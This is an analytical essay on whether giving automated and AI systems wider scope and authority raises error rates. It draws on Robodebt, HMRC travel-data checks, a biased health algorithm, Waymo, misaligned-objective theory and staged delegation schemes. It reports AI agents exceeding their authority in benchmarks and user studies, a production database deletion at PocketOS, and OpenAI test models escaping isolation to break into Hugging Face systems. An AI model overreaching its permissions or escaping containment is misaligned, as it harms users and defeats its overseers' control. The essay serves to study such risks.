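In November 2019, the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. By then it had raised about A$1.7 billion in such debts against more than 400,000 people. These totals don't give an error rate, because some of those people did owe money, though not necessarily the amount in the letter. The main cause of the harm was the faulty rule. Without the manual check, the rule decided cases that officials could have settled with a payslip, and applying it to a larger population increased the total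 harm.

### Travel records and child benefit

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. Some move abroad and don't tell HMRC. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) examines how HMRC looked for them using airline passenger records from the Home Office, the interior ministry. HMRC tested this method before using it widely, and then changed the method.

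In the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have left the UK for at least 12 weeks. HMRC then removed cases with an obvious explanation. The most important check used PAYE, the payroll tax system, which shows whether a person still has a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the country.

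The pilot is a real example of the base-rate formula. HMRC eventually confirmed 2,245 people as ineligible, which is 1.1% of the sample. About 2,000 matches were wrong. That was 47% of all matches, but the false-alarm rate was only about 1% because nearly all of the 200,000 claimants were eligible. These figures are close to the middle row of the table at the start, where the base rate and the false-alarm rate are both 1%.

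The sample was random, so a larger search with the same method should have produced about the same share of wrong matches. But in the first national rollout, which began in August 2025, the share of suspensions that affected eligible people rose by about 20 percentage points.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered by the travel records | 12 months | Five years |
| Check for a UK job | Before suspension | After suspension |
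| Claimants whose payments HMRC suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 61% | 38% |
| Eligible, or cleared by the job check | 39% | 59% |
| Still undecided in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

HMRC had moved the job check to the end of the process. The government said in a parliamentary answer that this was to streamline the process (UK Parliament, 2025). HMRC told the auditors that it moved the check because the experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available in time, and it thought the check too difficult for the temporary workers who replaced them. HMRC staff decided on the move in a workshop, without formally assessing the risk to claimants.

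When calls from claimants increased in October, HMRC trained the new staff to do a simpler version of the check. This simpler check cleared 5,327 people, whose payments HMRC then restored. If HMRC had done it first, it would have suspended 18,467 claimants, 48% of them eligible. The missing check therefore explains roughly half of the rise from 39% to 59%.

The five-year window may explain some of the rest. A person who spent four months abroad in 2021 and then came home could appear in the new search but not in a search of the past year. The longer period also made HMRC more likely to question a claim for a child born after the trip. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout started.

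HMRC offers another explanation for the difference. During the rollout, it began letting people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. This made it easier to prove eligibility, so the 59% may include some people who had moved away. HMRC also gave claimants the benefit of the doubt in the simplified job check. For these reasons, the National Audit Office warns that the two stages are hard to compare.

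The travel records were faulty from the beginning. They listed people who had booked a flight, whether or not they boarded it. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The records also covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came back by ferry seemed to have stayed there. About 800 of the claimants in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland, where people often return from trips by flying to Dublin and crossing the land border.

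The Home Office had told HMRC not to rely on the records alone to determine where someone lived. In the pilot, the job check made up for some of the records' faults, and without that check the same records caused more wrong suspensions. The poor data and the removal of review therefore both contributed to the errors. Population growth contributed to the rise in the number of wrong suspensions, from about 1,400 to about 14,000, but it can't explain why the share of wrong suspensions rose.

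HMRC says that it did not automate any of these decisions, and that staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. But the staff did not look at the evidence most likely to show that the travel record was misleading, and this kind of human involvement protects claimants no better than a program would.

Claimants had to correct the error themselves. Travellers to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC had closed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so some eligible families waited months for a decision. It has paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. Through the rollout, HMRC also found about 9,000 ineligible claims and estimates the savings at £60 million, though it had expected £128 million in the first year.

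For a second rollout in March 2026, HMRC moved the job check back to the start of the process and added ferry and rail records. It also stopped suspending payments at the start of an enquiry and now gives claimants at least a month to reply first. Even if the share of wrong flags stayed at 59%, most wrongly flagged families would have to answer a letter but would not lose payments while HMRC checked.

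## How a wider scope can lower the error rate

The strongest reason to doubt that a wider scope always raises the error rate is that a system can also make errors by taking too little into account. Robodebt, for example, had great power over claimants but calculated many debts from a single annual income figure. Error rates on wide tasks can also fall, as the recent gains on freelance projects and the million-move Tower of Hanoi solution show.

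The five parts of scope describe what a system has to decide and what it may do. They leave out the scope of its objective, which is how many of the things people care about are included in its goal. Suppose a calendar assistant may cancel any meeting, and its only goal is to free as many hours as possible. It would best achieve that goal by cancelling everything. If its goal also included keeping clients and finishing work on time, it would cancel far fewer meetings, even with the same powers.

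### Narrow objectives and wide powers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. The agent keeps changing the world to score higher on its objective until it reaches physical limits.

Their example is a video site whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. A simpler version has only two attributes, ad revenue (r) and well-being (w), neither of which can fall below zero. The owner values r + w, but the two attributes compete for viewers' limited attention, so r² + w² can't exceed 100. The agent's objective is r alone.

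| Stage | Revenue (r) | Well-being (w) | Value to the owner (r + w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early gains | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Best total | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Later losses | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The agent's early changes help the owner, because the site starts with plenty of well-being and little revenue. Once the two are equal, each further gain in revenue is smaller than the loss in well-being. A trial that stopped at the second row would have looked like a success. An agent with the same powers but the objective r + w would stop where the total is highest.

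The loss depends on three conditions. First, the attributes must share resources, so that raising one eventually means lowering another. Second, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Formally, for any level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). Diminishing returns on every attribute ensure this, given some technical assumptions. Third, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If something kept well-being from dropping below 6, the agent would stop at r = 8, and the owner would still be better off than at the start. When all three conditions hold and the omitted attribute has no lower bound, the owner's loss can grow without limit.

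The result holds for any objective that omits even one attribute, which weakens the model's support for broad objectives. In the four-attribute example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the objective, and each pair eventually left the designers worse off than at the start. A broader objective therefore guarantees safety only if it is complete, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a complete objective impractical, if not impossible, to write.

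They also propose two remedies that restrict the agent instead. One is to forbid it to change anything its objective omits. In the two-attribute example, this would prevent the loss but also any gain, because the site is already using all its resources. The other is to have people revise the objective at regular intervals, which works if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting how strongly a system can optimise. So the model is an argument against combining a narrow objective with wide powers, and a designer can change either one.

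### Predicting cost instead of need

A health care program used across the United States shows how much damage a badly chosen objective can do. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the program's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The scores predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, but the hospital used them to find patients with complex needs, who could then get extra help from dedicated nurses. It automatically selected the top 3% for this help and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

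The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this gap to spending. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care.

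The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. In a more realistic test, they trained new programs on the same data to predict different outcomes. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the program predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

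Human review corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Doctors worked from a list that the program had ranked by the wrong measure.

This case is good evidence that a system can be accurate by its own objective and still make many errors by the standard people care about. It is weaker evidence that a wider scope reduces errors, because the better target was also a single number. Predicting chronic conditions worked better because it was closer to what the hospital wanted to know. The program also gave some of its limited places to healthier patients when sicker ones needed the help more, but it didn't make anyone's health worse in the way the model's agent drives down well-being.

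### General models and specialised ones

A wider scope can also improve accuracy by giving a system more examples to learn from. If ten hospitals each have 40 patients with a rare disease, a program trained on all 400 has ten times as many examples as a program trained at one hospital, which cuts the random error in an estimated rate by a factor of about three. Pooling works less well if the disease looks different from one hospital to the next. More context can also help with a single case. For example, HMRC's payroll check cleared families whose travel records were misleading.

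Skills may also transfer between tasks. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compared a large general science model with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78 on predicting how brightly proteins fluoresce, and the specialist scored 3. But the general model was much larger, and its developers had rewritten the training text to be more fluent, so breadth may explain only part of the gap.

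*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a model with no avoidable error on an even mixture of tasks also has none on each separate task. This gives a reason to expect some advantage from a wider scope. A specialist may never learn distinctions that its own task doesn't require, and it will do worse than a generalist with no avoidable error wherever those distinctions matter. For example, a tank recogniser trained only in deserts might do worse in snow. But real models make avoidable errors, and a generalist that is good on average can still be poor at one task.

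General models mostly did better than specialists in a recent test. *Generalist vs. Specialist Vision Models for Building Attributes* (2026) compared how well the two kinds of model identified features of buildings, such as wall material, roof shape and the number of floors. The specialists were clearly worse than the best general model in 15 of 22 comparisons, and no model clearly beat Claude in any of the 15 test conditions. The specialists performed about as well as the general models mainly on the tasks they were designed for. One matched the general models on the three roof shapes it was built to recognise. Another scored 87.8% on walls in London, one of the cities in its training data, against 92.7% for the best general model, a gap that could be due to chance.

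Specialised methods still beat general models at some tasks. In *One Table, Many Queries* (2026), a test on tabular data, a set of specialised methods outperformed every general model on numerical fidelity, meaning how closely generated data match the real data. General models did better on how useful the generated data were.

The results in medicine are mixed:

| Test | Better performer | Result |
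|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer care | General | Blinded raters preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to the specialised OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed |
| Doctors' real queries | Specialist | Experts ranked OpenEvidence first |
| Simulated digestive cases | Specialist | GastroGPT scored 8.3 out of 10, and general models scored 5.6 to 7.8 |

OpenEvidence lost in *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* and won in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), so the ranking seems to depend on the questions and the competitors. The specialist tool's own developers reported the third result, in *GastroGPT*.

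*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a paired comparison, because it tests models before and after specialised training. After this training, several models did better on medical exam questions but worse on more realistic clinical problems. The training had apparently prepared them for exams at the expense of other medical reasoning. Different training data might have avoided this.

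*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) points out that even if a general model matches a specialist's accuracy, it may still cost more to run or fail more often in unusual conditions. The review also notes that language models often work best when they direct specialised tools, so a user may not have to choose between a general model and a specialist.

These tests vary how much a model has learned but keep the task the same. A general model that only has to identify a roof has a narrow scope, however much else it has learned. The results are a reason to consider broadly trained models even for narrow jobs, but they don't show that the same model would make fewer errors if it also had to value the house and set the insurance premium.

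### Waymo's new cities

Waymo's driverless taxi service is a better test of wider scope, because the company has spent years extending one system to new places. The service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then began limited service in Austin in 2024 and later expanded to Atlanta. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table shows Waymo's figures for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of who was at fault.

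| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The two newest areas have rates similar to the older ones. Atlanta's 0.81 comes from only about seven crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.7, but even the top of that range is far below the human benchmark. The reductions have persisted as the service has grown. Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. At 271.3 million miles, the figures were 93% and 96%, although nearly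 four fifths of those miles were not in the earlier study.

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage records for human drivers in the same counties. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without this adjustment, the overall benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober person.

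Independent researchers also found fewer crashes, though with more variation between cities. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counts any crash that a person would typically report to the police, including those with only property damage. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', but it was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's later injury figures for the city are much better.

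Gathering useful evidence about the worst crashes in a new city takes a long time. Waymo cites Atlanta as an example of safety holding up in a new environment. It reports that its cars had no serious-injury crashes there in 5.4 million miles, when human drivers would have had about 1.2. But if Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be a 30% chance of no such crashes over that distance. The company's results for less severe injuries in Atlanta are much stronger evidence. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven enough miles.

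### Freeways and construction zones

The crash rates above exclude freeways, where Waymo has had its clearest failures. By November 2026, it had opened freeways to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). In May it had paused freeway driving in several cities to improve how the cars handled construction zones. In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because the software had failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

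The problem recurred, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were blocking traffic (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and the cars hit nothing. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

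These incidents don't provide an error rate, but they show that new conditions can lead to errors that a good record elsewhere doesn't predict. Crash rates also don't count a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything, even though it puts workers in danger.

Waymo's record is better evidence for careful expansion than for the claim that a wider scope is harmless. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a process that includes trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads. Waymo chose which cities to enter next, and none of the cities in its crash data gets much snow. Its software also changed over the years, and remote staff can give its cars guidance in difficult situations. Better software and human help could have offset any extra errors from the new cities, so the stable crash rates don't show what would have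 happened if Waymo had expanded everywhere at once.

The same company expanded to freeways before it had solved the problem of construction zones, and its first corrections didn't stop the cars from entering them. California now requires evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the cars return to freeways.

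## Widening a system's authority in stages

California's condition for letting Waymo back onto its freeways is an example of staged delegation, in which people widen a system's authority step by step and require evidence before each step. The effect of a wider scope differs so much between systems that measuring it on a small scale is safer than guessing. Before each step, a company needs to know how low the error rate must be and how many trials would show that the system has reached it.

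### Comparing gains with losses

Widening a system's authority makes sense if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. Suppose a shop lets an agent approve refunds of $100. Each approval saves $3 of staff time, and 1% are mistakes that cost the shop the full $100. The expected loss is $1 per refund, so the shop gains an average of $2 on each.

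If the shop extends this to refunds of $1,000 and the error rate stays at 1%, the expected loss rises to $10, and the shop loses $7 on each refund. The larger refunds are worth automating only if the error rate is below 0.3%. To keep the expected loss at $1, the error rate has to fall to 0.1%. When a new stage multiplies the possible loss by ten, the error rate must fall tenfold to keep the expected loss level.

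The shop could also reduce its losses from mistakes by holding each $1,000 refund for a day. If a person catches nine in ten mistaken refunds in that time, the expected loss per refund returns to $1, even though the agent still errs 1% of the time. Such changes are often easier than improving the model.

The calculation depends on the error rate at the new stage, which the company hasn't observed yet. People who want to cheat the shop may prefer large refunds, which would make 1% too optimistic. Under the rule, a certain loss of $1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million are also equally bad. A business that couldn't survive losing $1 million should cap the largest possible loss, whatever the average loss is.

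### What a clean trial can certify

If an agent errs in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the probability that it handles n cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3. After n cases without an error, 3/n is therefore an upper bound on the error rate with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 cases without an error support a rate below 1 in 1,000. If the agent makes one error, it takes about 4,700 cases in total to support the same rate.

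The table applies this to a shop that handles 200 refunds a day and wants to keep the expected loss at $1 per refund.

| Cost of a mistake | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days |
| $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years |

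These figures assume independent trials, but repeated runs of the same task often aren't independent. In AuthorizationBench, an agent that overreached on a task once tended to overreach on it again. Suppose a company runs 30 tasks 100 times each, and the agent always passes or always fails any given task. The company has 3,000 runs but only 30 independent trials, which support an error rate below 10%.

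The bound also covers only the errors that someone notices. If reviewers notice half of them, 3,000 cases with no reported errors support only a bound of 1 in 500. A company can also mislead itself by repeating a trial until the agent passes. An agent that errs once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of getting through a 3,000-case trial without an error, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such trials.

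Above all, the result applies only to cases like those in the trial. Processing three thousand refunds without error in a quiet month is weak evidence of how a system will perform in the week after Christmas. The Air Force's target recogniser failed when the sensor and angle changed.

Testing for very rare harms takes an impractical number of trials. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same calculation to driverless cars. Road crashes in the US killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no more deadly, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

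Waymo's 271 million miles by June 2026 would fall just short of this distance even if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo also changed its software over those miles, so not all of them are evidence about the current version.

A company therefore can't finish this kind of trial before putting a system into use. It can instead count more common errors that might lead to the rare one, such as crashes with minor injuries. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only about 3.9 million miles. But the company has to choose the right warning sign. Waymo's injury figures did not indicate that its cars would drive into closed freeway lanes.

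### Three existing schemes

Governments and companies already use stages, but they differ in what they limit and in how much evidence they require.

| Scheme | What it limits | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that attack without further input from an operator | Senior review, unless the weapon is exempt |
| Permission modes in coding agents | Actions that run without the user's approval | The user changes a setting |
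| OpenAI's deployment stages | What a model can reach, and who can use it | A safety review |

The US Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator action. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS, points out that the directive doesn't ban these weapons or require a human in the loop. Anyone in the department who wants to develop such a weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. The 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

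One exemption from review covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot had a similar role in 2003, and its operators still shot down two friendly aircraft, so human supervision alone is a weak reason to skip a review.

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also leaves a gap, because it excludes software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. An officer could approve Maven's recommendations unread, providing little check, and the system would still fall outside the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should explicitly cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. But if the new definition still depends on whether an operator intervenes, quick approval will still keep such software outside it.

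A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. In July the update was still pending, according to the legal and policy site Just Security. A yearly review is sensible because a weapon's software can change much faster than a policy revised once a decade.

Permissions for coding agents are more flexible, but granting them requires much less evidence. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how Claude Code lets users allow, forbid or require approval for particular commands, files and websites. In its auto mode, a model reviews actions on the user's behalf. OpenAI's Codex combines approval modes with fixed rules and a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. These controls can confine an agent very precisely, but a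 user can grant wide authority on the first day, without any record of how often the agent errs on that kind of work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets three stages for a whole model: research, use by staff and release to customers. It requires a review before the model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the model works in an isolated environment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training has no internet connection and that monitoring software halts a job if a model gets online anyway. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

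A fast stop limits the damage from a long series of bad actions, but it can't prevent a quick one like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Isolation therefore matters more than the stop order, but a stage limits losses only if its isolation holds, and isolation can fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in internal security tests earlier in 2026, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests, so the incident doesn't show how often a released model would do this.

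The staff stage has already proved useful once. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had not caught. Customers would have been the first to find these failures if OpenAI had released the model directly. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs.

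It is harder to judge how strict the reviews are. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing the most advanced training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" and admits it is hard to reach, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

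### Authority based on an agent's record

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a more general scheme for a market in which people and AI agents would assign tasks to one another. An agent with little reputation would face spending caps and compulsory oversight, while one with a good record would work with few interruptions. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but in areas such as health care they would receive access only for the duration of a task, sometimes with a person's approval. Software would cancel an agent's permissions at once if its reputation suddenly dropped.

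They also want tasks to be divided, before anyone delegates them, into pieces small enough that someone can verify an agent's work on each with reasonable effort. They call this rule contract-first decomposition.

The paper proposes a design without testing it, but earlier experiments are relevant to several of its parts. The million-move Tower of Hanoi solution supports contract-first decomposition, because each move was small enough to check by voting. The research projects are a harder case, because nobody could have listed the right subtasks in advance and the agents' main mistake was in choosing what to do next. The maintainers' reviews of AI patches also showed that work can pass a check without being good. For tasks like these, the rule would often mean that a person has to check the work, or that nobody should delegate the task yet.

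Narrow, temporary access is better supported. Like a password limited to the trial copy at PocketOS, it protects the user even if the agent's judgement is poor.

Reputation is a weaker basis for authority. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. Suppose one agent completes 99% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If only 2% of its tasks are hard, its overall success rate is 98%. A better agent that completes 99% of easy tasks and 90% of hard ones has a success rate of 94.5% if half its tasks are hard. Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate skills, which would help.

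The credentials would have to be specific, however, because the same model can overreach far more in one harness than in another. An agent's completion rate is also a poor guide to how often it overreaches. A useful record would list the model, harness, permissions and kind of task, and would count overreach separately from failure.

Automatic cancellation could work if there are enough cases. Suppose the shop withdraws the agent's authority whenever it finds three or more errors in a batch of 300 refunds. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, this happens by chance in about 0.4% of batches. If the rate rises to 1 in 100, the rule triggers in 58% of batches, and within two batches 82% of the time. At 200 refunds a day, two batches take three days. An agent that makes one large decision a month would produce too little data for such a rule.

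Tomašev and colleagues also suggest interrupting people only when a task is important or the system is uncertain. Importance is a reasonable trigger, but a system's own uncertainty is too unreliable, because it can be confident and wrong, as the Air Force's target recogniser was. The trigger should depend on facts that other software can check, such as whether an action can be undone.

### Asking before acting

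An agent can also widen its own authority in small steps by asking the user before it does something doubtful. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well models judge when to ask. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the agent could either move a file to the Trash or delete it permanently. Ten models chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

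Pochampally then gave the models 48 of these scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models could still ask the user at any point, but every model asked less often than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked a question in 4.2% of its runs. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rates were 40.0% and 6.7%.

This drop may come from how the two tasks were set up rather than from acting itself. The models judged a specific action using a menu that mentioned permission, but when acting they had to work out the action themselves, with no mention of permission. Real requests rarely come with such a menu, so a company that sets a model's authority by asking what it would do will still overestimate how often the model checks with the user. The company needs to watch the model do the work instead.

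A model's agreement with human judgement is also weak evidence that it can identify when human input is needed. To show that high agreement can be misleading, Pochampally looked at the scenarios and then wrote a simple rule that checked for certain words, such as those suggesting risk. The rule matched the majority view of three human annotators in 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the action was reversible.

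The annotators, all computer science students, often disagreed about when an agent should ask. In 8 of the 12 scenarios where the user had not requested the proposed action, most annotators would still have let the agent go ahead. People may therefore welcome more initiative than a strict definition of overreach allows, at least when little is at stake.

The models did much better with explicit rules. When a written policy determined whether to act or ask, the three models Pochampally tested scored 97.3% to 100%, averaging their accuracy on cases that called for acting with their accuracy on cases that called for asking. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions. The cases were short and mostly artificial, and an agent may lose track of a rule during a long task, as Summer Yue's did. Still, the shop would do better to tell its agent that every refund above $100 needs approval than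 to tell it to ask whenever a refund seems risky.

Asking the user is associated with less overreach. In AuthorizationBench, agents contacted the user before finishing in 32% of runs, and they overreached in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. After allowing for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overreach were about 40% lower when the agent had asked. Asking may not be the cause, because an agent careful enough to ask may also be careful in other ways. Even if asking caused the whole difference, making agents ask in every run would lower the overall rate only from 19.2% to 14.0%.

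The benefit could be smaller with real people. The user in this test was another AI model instructed to refuse any action outside the agent's authority, and human users are less consistent.

Agents may also fail to notice that they need to ask. Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another* that an agent can keep a legitimate goal while looking for workarounds that exceed its authority. She proposes that the surrounding software require fresh authorisation whenever the task changes materially. At PocketOS, the move from the trial copy to the production database would have been such a change. But a material change is hard to define. A switch to another database is easy to detect, while a shift from advising on a text to rewriting it is much harder.

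### Approval fatigue

If agents ask too often, people may stop reading the questions. In a 2026 article on Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Judging whether those users are careless also requires knowing which commands were bad. If 7% were bad, users could reach the same approval rate by rejecting exactly those commands, or by rejecting 7% at random and approving 93% of the bad ones.

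Yan did this in an August 2026 experiment in which 113 people without a professional background in software each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

One group approved or denied every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions and passed doubtful ones to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act.

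| | User approves each action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The users' own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than approving each action did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the rules and the model's review is less certain. Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

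Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later, and then approved most of the overreach when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Choosing more carefully which actions to ask users about didn't solve the problem either. The reviewing model passed all seven overreach actions to the user and only three of the eleven necessary ones, but users in that group still approved 46% of the overreach. Even if a system picks the right actions for a person to check, the result still depends on what the person decides in the next few seconds.

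An action that a user knowingly approves is arguably no longer overreach. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was harmless and possibly helpful. But participants in the rules group had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take certain actions, and when 56 of these came up for approval, they allowed 24. The details may have persuaded them, or they may have clicked too quickly. No real money or messages were at risk, so people might be more careful with their own accounts.

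None of the assistant's tasks required private information, so a firm rule of "never" would have prevented some of this overreach without interrupting anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, probably because they couldn't know in advance that the tasks wouldn't need the information. Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated decisions and propose a narrower rule, for example allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. This would stage delegation according to the user's own choices, but careless approvals would become permanent permissions. The software should therefore require more evidence for a permission than for a restriction.

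Even a firm rule needs reliable software to enforce it. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. For the most damaging actions, withholding the password from the agent is safer than relying on a program to recognise the danger.

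### The cost of waiting

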